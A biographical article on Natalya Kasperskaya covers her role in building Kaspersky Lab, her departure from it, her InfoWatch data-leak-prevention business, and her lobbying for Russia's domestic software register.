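# Natalya Kasperskaya: Kaspersky Lab, InfoWatch and lobbying for Russian software

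## Education and the building of Kaspersky Lab, 1984–2012

Natalya Kasperskaya (born in Moscow in 1966) is a Russian software entrepreneur and a lobbyist for the country's software makers. In 1997 she co-founded Kaspersky Lab, the antivirus company that carries the surname of her then husband, Eugene Kaspersky, and she was its chief executive until 2007. She is now president of InfoWatch, a group of companies that sells data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects data leaving an organisation's computers and flags or blocks confidential material. Meduza's *Kaspersky Lab co-founder says FSB unit overseeing internet blocking has no idea* (2026) still links her to both companies, although she has owned no part of Kaspersky Lab since February 2012. Her name appears as Natalya Kaspersky in her firms' English documents.

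After attending a physics and mathematics school attached to the Moscow Aviation Institute, Kasperskaya missed a place at Moscow State University by half a point. She studied applied mathematics at the Moscow Institute of Electronic Machine Building instead, from 1984 to 1989, and her diploma project was a mathematical model of a nuclear reactor's cooling system. She then worked for about half a year as a researcher at a Moscow design bureau before going on maternity leave. She also holds a bachelor's degree in business from Britain's Open University. She must have taken it after the company was under way, because in a March 2010 interview with Konstantinova in *Информация под защитой* ("Information under protection"), she recalled having no business education in 1997 and nowhere to get one.

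### From a KAMI shop to a company

In January 1994 Kasperskaya took a job selling software for about $50 a month in a shop that KAMI, a Moscow computer firm, had just opened. Her husband, Eugene Kaspersky, already worked for KAMI. According to Brookings' *Russia's Top Cyber Sleuth Foils US Spies, Helps Kremlin Pals*, a 2012 profile of him, he got the job through a former instructor at his KGB-backed cryptography institute, who owned the firm and somehow got him discharged from the army. At KAMI he led a small group writing AntiViral Toolkit Pro (AVP), a program that found and removed computer viruses.

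AVP was then bringing in $100 a month. Kasperskaya told Konstantinova that her managers noticed her enthusiasm and offered her the job of selling AVP. By September 1994 she headed its distribution.

About a year later she decided that AVP needed its own company, perhaps partly because the developers had to share its revenue with KAMI. The developers resisted because they thought a big company was safer. By her account, they left only when KAMI ran into serious problems and they had little choice. She counts KAMI's problems among several accidents that turned out well for Kaspersky Lab.

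Kaspersky, as the company is now called, gives 26 June 1997 as its founding date. Kasperskaya had a large say in the name. According to one account from 2008, the founders chose it because a dispute with an American partner stopped them from trading as AVP. The Russian edition of *Forbes* later reported that Eugene Kaspersky, the head of development, received 50 per cent of the shares, the programmers Alexey De-Monderik and Vadim Bogdanov 20 per cent each, and Kasperskaya, the chief executive, 10 per cent.

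The couple divorced in 1998 and agreed to tell nobody. The company was little more than a year old, and Kasperskaya feared that the market would react badly to a split between two founders, according to an earlier interview quoted in Kompaniya's *С оптимизмом, за безопасность* (2012) ("With optimism, for security"). They continued to work together for another nine years. He classified viruses in the lab while she ran sales and finance.

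### Selling abroad

Russians in the 1990s would not pay for something they could not touch, Kasperskaya told Konstantinova, so the company went straight to foreign buyers. She had begun dealing with foreign firms before the company existed. InfoWatch's *Natalya Kaspersky acquires G Data Software shares, joins board* (2012) dates her first contact with G Data, a German antivirus firm, to the 1996 CeBIT trade fair in Hanover, where the two sides agreed on a technology partnership. The announcement wrongly describes her as a director of Kaspersky Lab at the time. The founders did not set up the company until 1997, and she was still selling AVP at KAMI.

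The first foreign partners were mostly lone enthusiasts who liked the program. One provided servers in Europe, another worked on design, and a third advised on prices. This free help was valuable because the company's only income was from sales. Some partners were swindlers who underpaid or tried to steal the trademark. Kasperskaya thought AVP was one of the most technically advanced products of its day but lagged well behind its competitors in features.

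In 1998 the company licensed its antivirus engine, the part of the program that detects viruses, to the Finnish firm F-Secure for use in its own products. That same year Russia defaulted and the rouble collapsed. Competitors who billed in roubles lost almost all their income, while Kaspersky Lab had begun to receive foreign currency from Europe. Kasperskaya calls this luck. The timing was lucky, but the company would not have had the contract if it had done business only in Russia.

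After that the company relied on resellers. It took many of them from Trend Micro, McAfee and other strong rivals by offering better terms, better support and, in Kasperskaya's words, sincere human treatment. The contest was for good partners, "not so much for the brand". Eugene Kaspersky credited her with this side of the business. Finans's *Леди бизнеса* (2011) ("Business lady") quotes him saying that she began with almost no experience in sales or working with partners, but had a commercial streak and learned fast. He had no obvious reason to flatter her by then, so his account is more credible than hers.

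After first selling through resellers, the company opened offices in Britain in 1999, then Japan, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and China in 2003, and the United States in 2004. In *Касперская*, an interview with Shadrin (2012) for the news agency RIA Novosti, Kasperskaya recalled that the company had hoped to give some development work to Chinese programmers but gave up the idea, then needed two years to get a testing laboratory running properly. An American patent cost at least $10,000, which the company could not afford at first, so it began filing patents systematically only in 2005. The Russian state paid no attention to software firms in the late 1990s, and she could not imagine anyone at the communications ministry agreeing to talk to her.

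### How fast the company grew

The early sales figures come from Kasperskaya's interviews and the Russian business press. The 2009 figure comes from the company's executive director, Yevgeny Buyakin, in The Moscow Times' *Kaspersky Gets U.S. Investor* (2011).

| Year | Sales or revenue | Growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $100–200 a month | – |
| 1995 | over $130,000 | at least fiftyfold |
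| 1996 | over $600,000 | more than fourfold |
| 1997 | over $1 million | about 67% |
| 2001 | about $7 million | about 63% a year |
| 2006 | over $67 million | about 57% a year |
| 2009 | $391 million | about 80% a year |

Sales grew about 9.6-fold between 2001 and 2006, or about 57 per cent a year. Kasperskaya gave a higher rate in an August 2007 announcement from Kaspersky Lab (2007): "The company turnover increases more than 70% every year." At that rate, sales would have risen from $7 million in 2001 to about $99 million in 2006, about 50 per cent more than the reported figure. Growth may have exceeded 70 per cent in the most recent year or two, but it did not do so every year. Nor did sales double every year from 1997, as is often stated, since that would have given $16 million in 2001 rather than $7 million.

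The sources disagree about 2007. The Russian edition of *Forbes* gives $126 million and *Finans* gives $183 million, while Buyakin, then chief financial officer, spoke early in 2008 of about $200 million. The *Forbes* figure fits the earlier years better, since it means growth of 88 per cent on 2006, compared with 173 per cent for the *Finans* figure. The *Finans* figure fits the later years better. Reaching $391 million in 2009 would take growth of 46 per cent a year from $183 million but 76 per cent a year from $126 million, and *Forbes* itself reports growth of only 40 per cent for 2009. Perhaps the magazines were counting different things, which would explain why each figure fits only half of the series, but this is a guess. A firm that sells year-long licences has one total for licences sold and a smaller one for revenue earned so far, and the gap between them widens when sales rise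 quickly.

### August 2007

On 8 August 2007 the company announced a new nine-member board of directors, its highest governing body, which would set strategy and appoint the top managers. Kasperskaya became chair and Eugene Kaspersky chief executive. He listed "preparing for an IPO", a first sale of shares on a stock exchange, among the company's priorities, and said the shareholders unanimously supported the new board. The American version of the announcement (Kaspersky Lab, 2007) put more emphasis on the executives from foreign offices who were joining. Virus Bulletin's *Kaspersky shuffles structure ready for IPO* (2007), a trade report published the next day, accepted the company's account without question and described the people at the top as "largely unchanged".

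The Russian press gave a different account. According to *Kompaniya*, Eugene Kaspersky pushed his former wife out of running the company. The Russian edition of *Forbes* also wrote, in a 2014 history of the firm, that he removed her, and attributed this to their divorce and a widening difference of outlook. At the time, the weekly *Expert* ran its story under a headline that translates roughly as "'Split up' a second time".

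Neither version is well supported. The announcement is good evidence of who got which post, but it doesn't mention that Kasperskaya had been chief executive until then or explain why she stopped. Preparing for a listing is a reason to create a board, but not to replace the person in charge. *Virus Bulletin* added no reporting of its own. *Kompaniya* gives no source for its one sentence on the ousting, and its next sentence says she then founded InfoWatch, which had existed since 2003, so the article was not carefully checked.

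According to Finans, Kasperskaya said she had decided that the antivirus business needed professional managers and turned to InfoWatch. This explanation is a little odd, because the man who took over was a virus analyst with less commercial experience than she had. The timing also fits it poorly. She said in her 2010 interview that the trouble at InfoWatch became "absolutely clear" only by October 2007, two months after she had given up the bigger job. InfoWatch (2007) announced her appointment there, with a controlling stake, on 29 November.

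She probably did not give up the chief executive's post entirely by choice. The largest shareholder took it from her, she held the smallest stake of the original four, and her stated reason for leaving fits the facts poorly. But it would be an overstatement to say that he forced her out of the company, because she chaired its board for almost four more years and kept a large block of shares.

*Forbes* also suggests that Kasperskaya's departure as chief executive hurt the company, citing growth of 40 per cent in 2009, 13.7 per cent in 2011, 3 per cent in 2012 and 6 per cent in 2013. But 2009 was her second full year out of the job, and Buyakin reported a rise of 35 to 40 per cent for 2010, so any damage from her departure took more than three years to show. A company with revenue in the hundreds of millions would also have struggled to keep up its old pace under any chief executive.

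### The exit, 2011–2012

In January 2011 the American investment firm General Atlantic bought about 20 per cent of Kaspersky Lab and became its second-largest shareholder. It bought existing shares, so the money went to the sellers rather than the company. Kaspersky Lab (2011) described Eugene Kaspersky as the controlling shareholder and Kasperskaya as "a significant minority shareholder" in its announcement. The company kept the price confidential. The Moscow Times repeated a figure of $200 million, which the newspaper *Vedomosti* had obtained from one person familiar with the deal. The analyst Daly (2011), in *Kaspersky catches some cash*, calculated that this price valued the whole company at $1 billion. Market participants told Finans that the price was $260 million, which would value the company at $1.3 billion.

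Kasperskaya was one of the sellers. She also wanted the company to go public, which she thought would speed up its growth, but the shareholders could not agree.

Kasperskaya lost or gave up the chair in the summer of 2011. Shareholders met on 30 June to nominate a new board under rules that gave them proportional representation (Kaspersky Lab, 2011), and Eugene Kaspersky became chairman on 13 July. John Bernstein of General Atlantic joined the board (Jacob, 2011, *Kaspersky Lab announces changes to its corporate governance*). InfoWatch later described Kasperskaya as having resigned, but according to *Inside The Fight For The Soul Of Kaspersky Lab*, a Meduza investigation published by BuzzFeed News in January 2018, she was "not reelected". The accounts could both be true if she expected to lose the vote and did not stand.

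According to the investigation, her departure was part of a larger struggle in which managers with security-service backgrounds defeated the technical staff and the Western investors. Its main source, an anonymous former senior manager, considered the turning point to be April 2011, when kidnappers seized the founders' son Ivan on his way to work at InfoWatch and special forces freed him four days later. Soon afterwards, by this account, Eugene Kaspersky cancelled the listing and got rid of the American investors. The company denies any improper ties with security services. The quarrel over the listing began before the kidnapping, since *Finans* had described it in an issue dated weeks earlier.

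On 4 February 2012 Kaspersky Lab (2012) announced that it had used accumulated profits to buy back the shares of General Atlantic and "some other individual shareholders", whom it did not name. On 22 May, in a joint announcement with InfoWatch, Kaspersky Lab (2012) confirmed that it had bought all of Kasperskaya's shares in February. "Being a person of action I prefer to do business my way," she said. The company also agreed to sell her its remaining stake in InfoWatch.

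The size of the holding she sold is much less certain than the date of the sale. She began with 10 per cent, and the Russian magazine *Hacker* put her stake at around 30 per cent in 2007. Neither the company's announcements nor *Finans* explains the increase. It may have come from the divorce, since Russian family law by default divides equally what spouses acquire during a marriage, and the couple's founding stakes totalled 60 per cent. No source reports such a division, however, and it would have cut Eugene Kaspersky's stake to 30 per cent too, so he would have needed shares from somebody else to be the controlling shareholder he was in 2011. She could equally have reached 30 per cent by taking over one of the programmers' 20 per cent stakes.

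By January 2011 she probably had much less than that. *Finans* says only that she owned "less than 30 per cent" before the General Atlantic deal. She told the magazine that she had sold an insignificant part for a few million dollars and still had the third-largest stake. If General Atlantic came second with about 20 per cent, hers was smaller. At a valuation of $1 billion, each percentage point was worth $10 million, so she had sold less than one point and can't have started with much over 20 per cent. *Hacker* says the company bought her out in two steps, the first in 2007, which would explain the difference.

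Kasperskaya left the company in stages, and several accounts get the dates wrong. Some say she left in 2007, when she gave up only the chief executive's job. Others say she cut all ties in 2011, when she stepped down as chair but still owned shares. *Kompaniya* dates the General Atlantic sale to 2010, which is too early. An editor's note in Shadrin's interview lists her as chair from 1997 to 2011, but the company had no board until August 2007. Ekspert (2026) credits Eugene Kaspersky with running the company for almost 30 years, which includes the ten years when she ran it. bne IntelliNews' *Natalya Kasperskaya* notes that some people still connect her with the controversies around her former husband's firm, but she had owned no shares for five and a half years when the US government banned its software from federal computers in September 2017.

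## InfoWatch: from struggling subsidiary to data-protection group

InfoWatch, the company Kasperskaya kept when she sold her shares in Kaspersky Lab, grew out of a spam filter. In the early 2000s Kaspersky Lab sold a separate anti-spam product, using technology it had bought from Ashmanov and Partners. That firm belonged to Igor Ashmanov, whom she married in 2001. The filter analysed the text of incoming mail to identify likely spam. In 2001 somebody suggested using the same analysis on outgoing mail to detect possible leaks of company secrets. A pilot project worked, and in late 2003 Kaspersky Lab launched the first product and set up InfoWatch as a subsidiary to sell it.

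Accounts differ on whose idea it was. Kasperskaya told Konstantinova only that it occurred to "someone" at the company. IBTimes UK's *Creepy Russian tech lets employers spy on all mobile phone calls* credits her and dates the idea to 2003, two years too late. Others credit Ashmanov, who seems the most likely source because his firm had written the filter.

### How the software catches a customer list

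In the same 2010 interview, Kasperskaya complained that Russia's personal data law required companies to install antivirus software but not leak protection. She pointed out that antivirus software does not stop an employee from copying a database onto a USB stick to earn money on the side.

In a September 2012 interview with Prozorovsky for the Russian technology site CNews, Kasperskaya explained how InfoWatch's main product, Traffic Monitor, would deal with a salesperson who was about to join a competitor and wanted to take the customer list.

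Long before the theft, InfoWatch, the customer and the firm installing the system agree on what counts as confidential, and a semi-automatic tool sorts the customer's documents into categories. The customer list becomes one of the confidential samples. This stage is mostly consulting. Installing the software usually takes one to several days.

When the salesperson attaches the list to an email, the software turns the list's text into a vector, a row of numbers with one for each term. It then measures how close this vector is to those of the confidential samples. Kasperskaya did not say how InfoWatch measures closeness. A standard method is the cosine, which multiplies the two documents' counts for each term, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Documents with no terms in common score 0, and documents with the same terms in the same proportions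 score 1.

Here is an invented example with four words. The salesperson has pasted half of the list into a new file and added a remark about lunch.

| Word | Customer list (sample) | Salesperson's file | Ordinary email about lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| customer | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| phone | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| discount | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| lunch | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Cosine with the sample | 1 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

For the salesperson's file, the sum is 32 + 18 + 8 + 0 = 58 and the product of the two lengths is about 59. Dividing the sum by the product gives 0.98. Renaming the file or cutting it in half therefore doesn't hide the match. The system then blocks the message or alerts the security department, depending on its settings. A low threshold catches more leaks but also stops more harmless mail, which is why Kasperskaya emphasized the sorting stage so much.

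By 2010 Traffic Monitor also covered other routes the salesperson could try: webmail, online forums and chats, printing, and copying to discs and USB sticks. Scans and drawings were harder to check, and Kasperskaya admitted in 2012 that text analysis alone was not enough for manufacturers, whose secrets are often in images.

The last part was an archive of all outgoing traffic, which let an employer find out later who had sent what. Kasperskaya said few competitors stored all of it. An employer that had followed the right procedures could use the records in court.

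A DLP system monitors employees, because it can't find stolen data without scanning everyone's messages. InfoWatch's archive also kept the messages that contained no stolen data.

### The crisis of 2007 and the rescue

InfoWatch entered the leak-prevention market early. Kasperskaya said that the research firm IDC recognised leak prevention as a separate market only at the end of 2004. But by October 2007 InfoWatch's sales had fallen by 21 per cent and a new version of its product was a year late. Finans wrote that after four years' work the product had enormous problems. According to Kasperskaya, Kaspersky Lab was growing so fast that its managers had no time for the subsidiary.

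Kasperskaya recalled that Kaspersky Lab had three options. It could sell InfoWatch, but it had already invested heavily in a promising market and would not get a good price. It could hire a crisis manager, but suitable people were scarce and expensive. Or it could bring in an investor, and she offered to invest herself if she got a controlling stake.

InfoWatch announced the deal on 29 November 2007, less than four months after Kasperskaya had handed over the chief executive's job at Kaspersky Lab. She bought newly issued shares, so her money went to InfoWatch and not to its parent, Kaspersky Lab. She replaced Evgeny Preobrazhensky, who had run InfoWatch since 2004. Kaspersky Lab kept a blocking stake, a minority holding large enough to veto major decisions. The announcement did not give a price. Kasperskaya chaired Kaspersky Lab's board at the time, so she had an interest on both sides of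 the deal, and the explanation of why the other options would not work comes from her.

She started with the staff. Some had already left, and she dismissed others. The new team spent six months repairing the existing product, and version 3.1 came out in mid-2008. By her account, InfoWatch lost no customers in the period after the reorganisation, gained 18, sold extra modules to another 19, and tripled its income. She also said that customer satisfaction had tripled, but did not explain how this was measured.

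### Germany and the wrong sales model

Two of her early decisions went badly. InfoWatch had sold only in Russia, and she wanted to expand abroad, starting with Germany in 2008, but its language engine could not handle German. The engine had to recognise a word in all its forms, and German verbs can split. The prefix of *ablegen* ("to file"), for example, moves to the end of the clause in *ich lege ... ab*. German also joins nouns, so software that knows only *Kunde* ("customer") and *Liste* ("list") may miss *Kundenliste* ("customer list"). Nobody had tested this before InfoWatch entered the market, and Kasperskaya told Finans that the repairs took a year.

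The other mistake was trying to sell InfoWatch's product through partners. She believed that Kaspersky Lab owed its success to its partner network. But a reseller can sell antivirus software in a box, whereas a DLP system needs someone to work out what the customer's secrets are. Few partners had the skills to do this, and InfoWatch had to build its own support service from nothing. By 2012 she was telling Prozorovsky that DLP could not be sold "like pies".

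The buyers were mostly large companies. Oil and gas firms came first, because their main assets are information about deposits and a few specialists they fear losing. Banks came second, under pressure from the central bank and the personal data law, and telecoms companies third. At the end of 2009 InfoWatch released a simpler product for small and medium-sized firms, this time after commissioning market research.

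### Revenue and market share

The magazine Finans published estimates by the security site Anti-malware.ru that InfoWatch's revenue fell 31 per cent, from $7.2 million in 2008 to $5 million in 2009. The magazine blamed the financial crisis. In her March 2010 interview, Kasperskaya said that income had tripled in 2008 but did not mention the fall. In 2010 InfoWatch broke even for the first time before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. According to Russian press accounts, it made its first profit in 2012.

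Her claims about market share are harder to accept. She told Finans that InfoWatch had about half of the Russian DLP market in 2010, when Anti-malware.ru put the market at $18–20 million. Half of that is $9–10 million, so InfoWatch's revenue would have had to grow by 80 to 100 per cent in a year. This is possible after a slump, but the two estimates may also measure different things, such as what customers paid and what InfoWatch received after resellers took their cut.

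I would not put any weight on the highest figure, 70 per cent. It comes from a company profile, printed beside the 2010 interview, that attributes it to unnamed "experts". The profile also describes InfoWatch as expanding in Asia and America, but Kasperskaya says in the interview that its interests were still limited to Europe.

She claimed 60 per cent in an interview with Wilson for the finance magazine *Euromoney*, apparently in 2015. IBTimes UK gave almost 50 per cent in July 2016. InfoWatch was very probably the largest seller of DLP software in Russia throughout, but none of these figures comes with a published calculation.

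IBTimes UK also reported revenue of 1.1 billion roubles for 2015 and converted it to $172 million, but at the exchange rate of the time it was about $17 million. The Russian edition of *Forbes* put the figure at around $12 million.

### Ownership and the investments with Ashmanov

In May 2012, Kaspersky Lab agreed to sell Kasperskaya its remaining stake in InfoWatch, three months after it bought back her Kaspersky Lab shares. InfoWatch described the two deals as the last stage of a separation that the founders had agreed in 2011. The price was again not disclosed.

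Wilson wrote that Kasperskaya was then the only shareholder. Other accounts from about the same time list her deputy, Rustem Khairetdinov, as a co-owner. The InfoWatch page *About Company* names her as president of the group but does not list the shareholders, so her exact stake today is unclear.

By 2012 InfoWatch was itself a group of companies. In 2010 it had set up Kribrum with Ashmanov and Partners to monitor what people write online about companies, brands and individuals. Kribrum applied text analysis, which InfoWatch already used on private mail, to public posts. In 2011 InfoWatch bought the German firm cynapspro, later renamed EgoSecure, whose software protects individual computers. It also invested in a start-up whose software controls which programs employees can run.

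Kasperskaya also invested her own money. She told Finans she had put the few million dollars from her January 2011 sale of Kaspersky Lab shares into three start-ups, which she was developing with Ashmanov. The couple also co-own Nanosemantics, which makes chatbots. In 2012 she bought shares in G Data, the German antivirus firm she had first encountered in 1996, and joined its board. She described her role in her internet start-ups in 2010 as that of a co-investor and observer who discussed plans and results with the managers once a month.

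These businesses were worth much less than what she had made from antivirus software. Experts polled by the newspaper *Kommersant* in spring 2015 valued InfoWatch at $40–50 million, while *Forbes* estimated her fortune that year at $270 million.

### From documents to employees

"It's less about leakage prevention and more about internal protection," Kasperskaya told *SC Magazine* in 2010, in an interview that IBTimes UK later quoted. She added that employers could use the archive to see what share of an employee's messages had nothing to do with work. An InfoWatch leaflet for Person Monitor, an add-on to Traffic Monitor, advertises individual surveillance of people "under suspicion", including fraudsters, disloyal staff and employees who are looking for another job.

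In May 2016 InfoWatch revealed a prototype for intercepting mobile calls in offices, which Kasperskaya discussed with *Kommersant*, the news agency AFP and Bloomberg. Aleksei Rayevskiy of Zecurion, a competitor, explained the likely mechanism in UNIAN's *System of mobile traffic monitoring in offices created in Russia*. The employer would install a femtocell, a miniature base station that normally improves reception indoors. Mobile phones in the office would connect through it, and software would turn the conversations into text and search it for keywords.

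InfoWatch and the Center for Speech Technologies had developed a similar system for office landlines and Skype in 2012, according to EWDN's *New Russian software monitors office mobile phones*. This may explain why the reaction surprised Kasperskaya. "For us it was only another channel of communication," she told Moyon (2016), in *Russian hi-tech spy devices under attack over privacy fears*. The communications minister, Nikolai Nikiforov, said that tapping phones required a court ruling. He said elsewhere that employees would have to consent in their contracts. Sergei Naryshkin, the speaker of the lower house of parliament, feared abuse even with consent.

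Kasperskaya answered that a machine would analyse the calls without any human learning their contents. That is only partly true, since the system was meant to pass suspicious conversations to the security department. An employee's consent also does not cover the person at the other end of the line. InfoWatch said it would advise customers to monitor only company SIM cards, which made the plan easier to defend but less useful. According to the Russia Beyond The Headlines article, republished by EWDN, Alexei Lukatsky, a security consultant at Cisco, said that phone calls account for no more than 5 per cent of leaks and that a determined leaker would not talk in the office or on the company phone.

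It is unclear what became of the system. In June 2016 Moyon reported that InfoWatch had refrained from designing voice recognition because of the official objections. A month later IBTimes UK reported that the system could transcribe 35 languages, had advance orders from Indonesia and was due to launch by the end of the year. I found no report of a launch, and InfoWatch's product announcements from autumn 2026 include nothing for mobile calls.

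InfoWatch is still interested in individual employees. InfoWatch Prediction calculates the risk each person poses, and version 3.5 can produce a PDF report on a single employee, as CNews' *InfoWatch Prediction лучше адаптируется под нужды компании* (2026) ("InfoWatch Prediction adapts better to a company's needs") reported in August.

InfoWatch still sells Traffic Monitor. In November 2026 the company updated it along with Prediction and three other products, adding more protection against leaks through messengers, file-sharing services and generative AI models, according to CNews' *Обновление линейки InfoWatch расширяет границы защиты данных* (2026) ("InfoWatch update extends the boundaries of data protection").

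The newest product, Data Protector, examines files where they are stored and checks who has access to them. InfoWatch says the product can sort all of a company's data without anyone setting up rules first (CNews' *InfoWatch Data Protector защитит данные и права доступа к ним* (2026), "InfoWatch Data Protector will protect data and access rights"). If this works, it would remove much of the consulting that made DLP so hard to sell. In September InfoWatch also partnered with Web Control DC to offer control over administrators' accounts (CNews' *ГК InfoWatch расширила продуктовый портфель системой управления привилегированным доступом* (2026), "InfoWatch adds privileged-access management to its portfolio").

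### The company since 2022

InfoWatch's revenue rose by more than 50 per cent in 2024, to 3.9 billion roubles, and its net profit doubled, according to bne IntelliNews. These were the latest figures available in May 2026. They imply that revenue was less than 2.6 billion roubles in 2023 and had grown by at most 11 per cent a year between 2015 and 2023, with inflation accounting for a good part of that growth. Most of the growth in rouble revenue since 2015 may therefore have come in a few recent years.

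Some of the growth probably came from Western suppliers leaving Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and from the state pushing companies towards domestic software. Kasperskaya had already told Wilson around 2015 that import substitution was bringing her customers, and many of the group's 3,000 or more customers are state bodies. *Hacking and Firewalls Under Siege*, Sherman's 2025 study of three other Russian security firms (Kaspersky Lab, Security Code and Positive Technologies), found that all three had record revenue in 2024. But InfoWatch had less to gain than, say, a firewall maker, because Russian firms were already strong in DLP. By Kasperskaya's own count, there were about half a dozen of them in 2015. No source shows how much of InfoWatch's growth came from customers it took from departing foreign suppliers.

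Kasperskaya began the group's foreign expansion with Germany, but the group has since turned to other markets. It was selling in India and Malaysia by about 2015 and opened an office in Dubai in 2017. The company page now lists the former Soviet states, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, but not Europe. The page, which is probably out of date, also gives a staff of over 400, while bne IntelliNews gives more than 600. Neither source gives the share of revenue that comes from abroad.

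In June 2024, twelve years after Kasperskaya sold her shares in Kaspersky Lab, the United States sanctioned twelve of the company's executives, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Kaspersky Lab Leadership in Response to Continued Cybersecurity Risks*. The bne IntelliNews profile does not mention any sanctions on Kasperskaya or InfoWatch, though that doesn't prove there are none.

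The boom in Russian security software has since faded. According to CNews' November 2026 market review, a record number of suppliers reported lower revenue for 2025 because customers had become more careful about paying for new projects. The largest firms still grew modestly, while many small ones shrank. A market note from St Petersburg Polytechnic University names InfoWatch as the leader in data protection, so it may have done better than most, but only its own 2025 figures would show whether it did.

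## Lobbying for Russian software and advising the state

Kasperskaya has asked the Russian state to favour domestic software since at least 2014. InfoWatch is one of several hundred Russian software makers that gain when it does. She now speaks for them mainly through the trade association ARPP, also called "Otechestvennyi soft" ("Domestic Software"), whose board she chairs.

### Whom ARPP represents

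In 2009, a group of leading Russian developers founded ARPP, known in English as the Russian Software Products Association. bne IntelliNews names Kasperskaya as one of the founders. ARPP describes itself as the largest association of Russian makers of "replicable" software, meaning programs sold in many copies rather than systems built for one client. It has 14 committees, gives members legal and financial advice, finds them partners and represents their interests to officials. It wants the public sector to buy Russian programs and the industry's tax breaks to stay unchanged.

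In April 2023 ARPP had 263 member companies, with a combined 2022 turnover of 230 billion roubles. By 2026 it had more than 300 and put their turnover at $4.2 billion, or about 330 billion roubles at the July 2026 exchange rate. It doesn't say which year the dollar figure covers, so comparing the two totals could give a misleading picture of growth since 2022.

ARPP's members account for a small part of the country's IT business. Russian IT companies had revenue of 13.97 trillion roubles in 2025, according to Kapranov's (2026) article *Правительство сохранит налоговые льготы для ИТ-отрасли* ("Government to keep tax breaks for the IT industry") in the state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. That is more than 40 times the turnover of ARPP's members, though it includes many firms that do things other than write software. Only a fifth of the members work with foreign markets and the rest depend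 on customers at home, which helps explain why ARPP cares so much about public purchasing.

It is unclear when Kasperskaya became chair, but it was probably after December 2014, when she mentioned InfoWatch in an interview only as a member of ARPP. She still held the post on 3 July 2026, according to ComNews' *Глава АРПП раскритиковала законопроект Минцифры об ИИ* (2026) ("Head of ARPP criticises the digital ministry's AI bill"). ARPP also has an executive director, Renat Lashin, according to FedPress' biographical directory.

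### From processors to public purchasing

Kasperskaya's case for state help began with hardware and operating systems, which neither of her companies made. In her March 2010 interview with Konstantinova, she said Russia had fallen behind the West in the fundamentals of computing, although the Soviet Union had once had a fairly strong processor industry. Without that foundation, she said, Russian programmers would end up writing increasingly simple applications for Windows.

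Kasperskaya did not expect a Russian operating system to compete with Microsoft's. She thought developing one was still worthwhile because it would train people who understood how such systems work and could teach others. She believed only the state was strong enough to take it on.

By the end of 2014, the year of the first Western sanctions over Ukraine, the government had adopted import substitution, the policy of replacing foreign products with domestic ones. Kasperskaya set out her position that December in an interview with PIR Center, a Moscow think tank, titled *Идею налога на разработчиков программного обеспечения я категорически не поддерживаю* (2014) ("I categorically do not support the idea of a tax on software developers"). She now argued that Russia should decide what to develop in the next five or six years, such as an operating system and a BIOS (the program that starts a computer),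 and leave processors for the longer term. She said an operating system that ordinary people would install on any device was "infinitely far" away, but one for a limited set of government tasks was quite feasible.

Kasperskaya said the existing state funds were big enough and only needed to concentrate on import substitution. She did not want new tax breaks either, as long as the government kept the old ones. The most useful of these was the reduced rate of social contributions on wages, because wages made up 75 per cent of a developer's costs.

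The tax in the interview's title was a proposed levy on all software developers. Kasperskaya argued that the burden would fall on Russian developers rather than foreign ones. Foreign companies earned only a minor part of their revenue in Russia, she argued, so the levy would not hurt them much. They could also avoid it altogether by supplying their products from abroad, since they had only representative offices in Russia. Russia could not charge customs duties on those products because of its membership of the World Trade Organization.

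Kasperskaya wanted Russian software to have an advantage in public purchasing. This required an official way to identify it, and she proposed a register.

### What the register requires and what it gives

In June 2015, Russia passed a law creating a register of Russian software. Government Resolution No. 1236 of 16 November 2015 set the rules that public buyers had to follow from 1 January 2016.

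Suppose a regional health department wants a program for editing documents. It first looks in the register for programs of that class. It can buy a foreign program only if the register has none in that class, or if none of those listed has the functions or technical properties it needs. In either case it must publish its reasons. A department that preferred Microsoft's software could keep it under the second exception by writing requirements that only Microsoft could meet.

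To enter the register under the 2015 rules, a program had to belong to the Russian state, a Russian citizen or a company more than half owned by Russians. Payments to foreigners, such as licence fees, had to be less than 30 per cent of the program's revenue, and the program had to be legally on sale in Russia. The rules set no conditions on quality or security. In November 2026 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, said that software made with generative AI would face no restrictions on entering the register, according to CNews (2026). About 90 per cent of Russian software firms already use such tools.

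Listing has also brought a tax advantage since 2021, when the government limited an exemption from value added tax (VAT) on software licences to programs in the register. At the standard rate of 22 per cent, a buyer that cannot reclaim VAT pays 122,000 roubles for an unlisted program priced at 100,000 before tax, but 100,000 for a listed one. The seller of the listed program, however, can't reclaim the VAT on its own purchases. Kasperskaya explained in 2014 that this costs developers little because they spend most of their money on wages, which carry no VAT. Foreign sellers also had the exemption at that time.

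After the finance ministry proposed abolishing this exemption, ARPP's demands in 2025 included keeping it. The exemption survived, and in May 2026 Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin promised to preserve it in full and extend it to programs supplied as cloud services, according to Open Systems' *Льготу по НДС распространят на российские облачные сервисы* (2026) ("VAT break to cover Russian cloud services").

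A maker can lose all this by neglecting its register entry. The Ricore group introduced one of the best-known Russian BIOS programs in 2018, within the five or six years Kasperskaya had suggested for such a product. On 12 May 2026 the ministry removed it from the register because its entry was out of date and Ricore had not answered a request for new information, according to www1.ru's *The first Russian BIOS was removed from the register of domestic software* (2026).

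### How much of the register was her doing

The register that Russia adopted is close to the one Kasperskaya described, and in one respect tougher.

| | Her proposal, December 2014 | Rules from January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Communications ministry | Communications ministry |
| Role of the industry | Supervises the process | Sits on an expert council that gives opinions on applications |
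| Advantage in public purchasing | Preference over foreign software | Ban on foreign software, with two exceptions |
| Help for state companies that buy Russian | Possibly tax breaks or subsidies | None |

Her proposal suggests that she and the ministry wanted the same thing, but it is weaker evidence that she persuaded the ministry. She said in the interview that developers, industry associations and the industry as a whole were calling for these measures. According to www1.ru (2025), the initiative came from the ministry. With sanctions in force and import substitution already official policy, Russia would very likely have set up something similar without her.

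The register grew quickly, and by November 2025 it held more than 28,000 programs from over 10,000 rights holders. ARPP's members can make up at most about 3 per cent of them.

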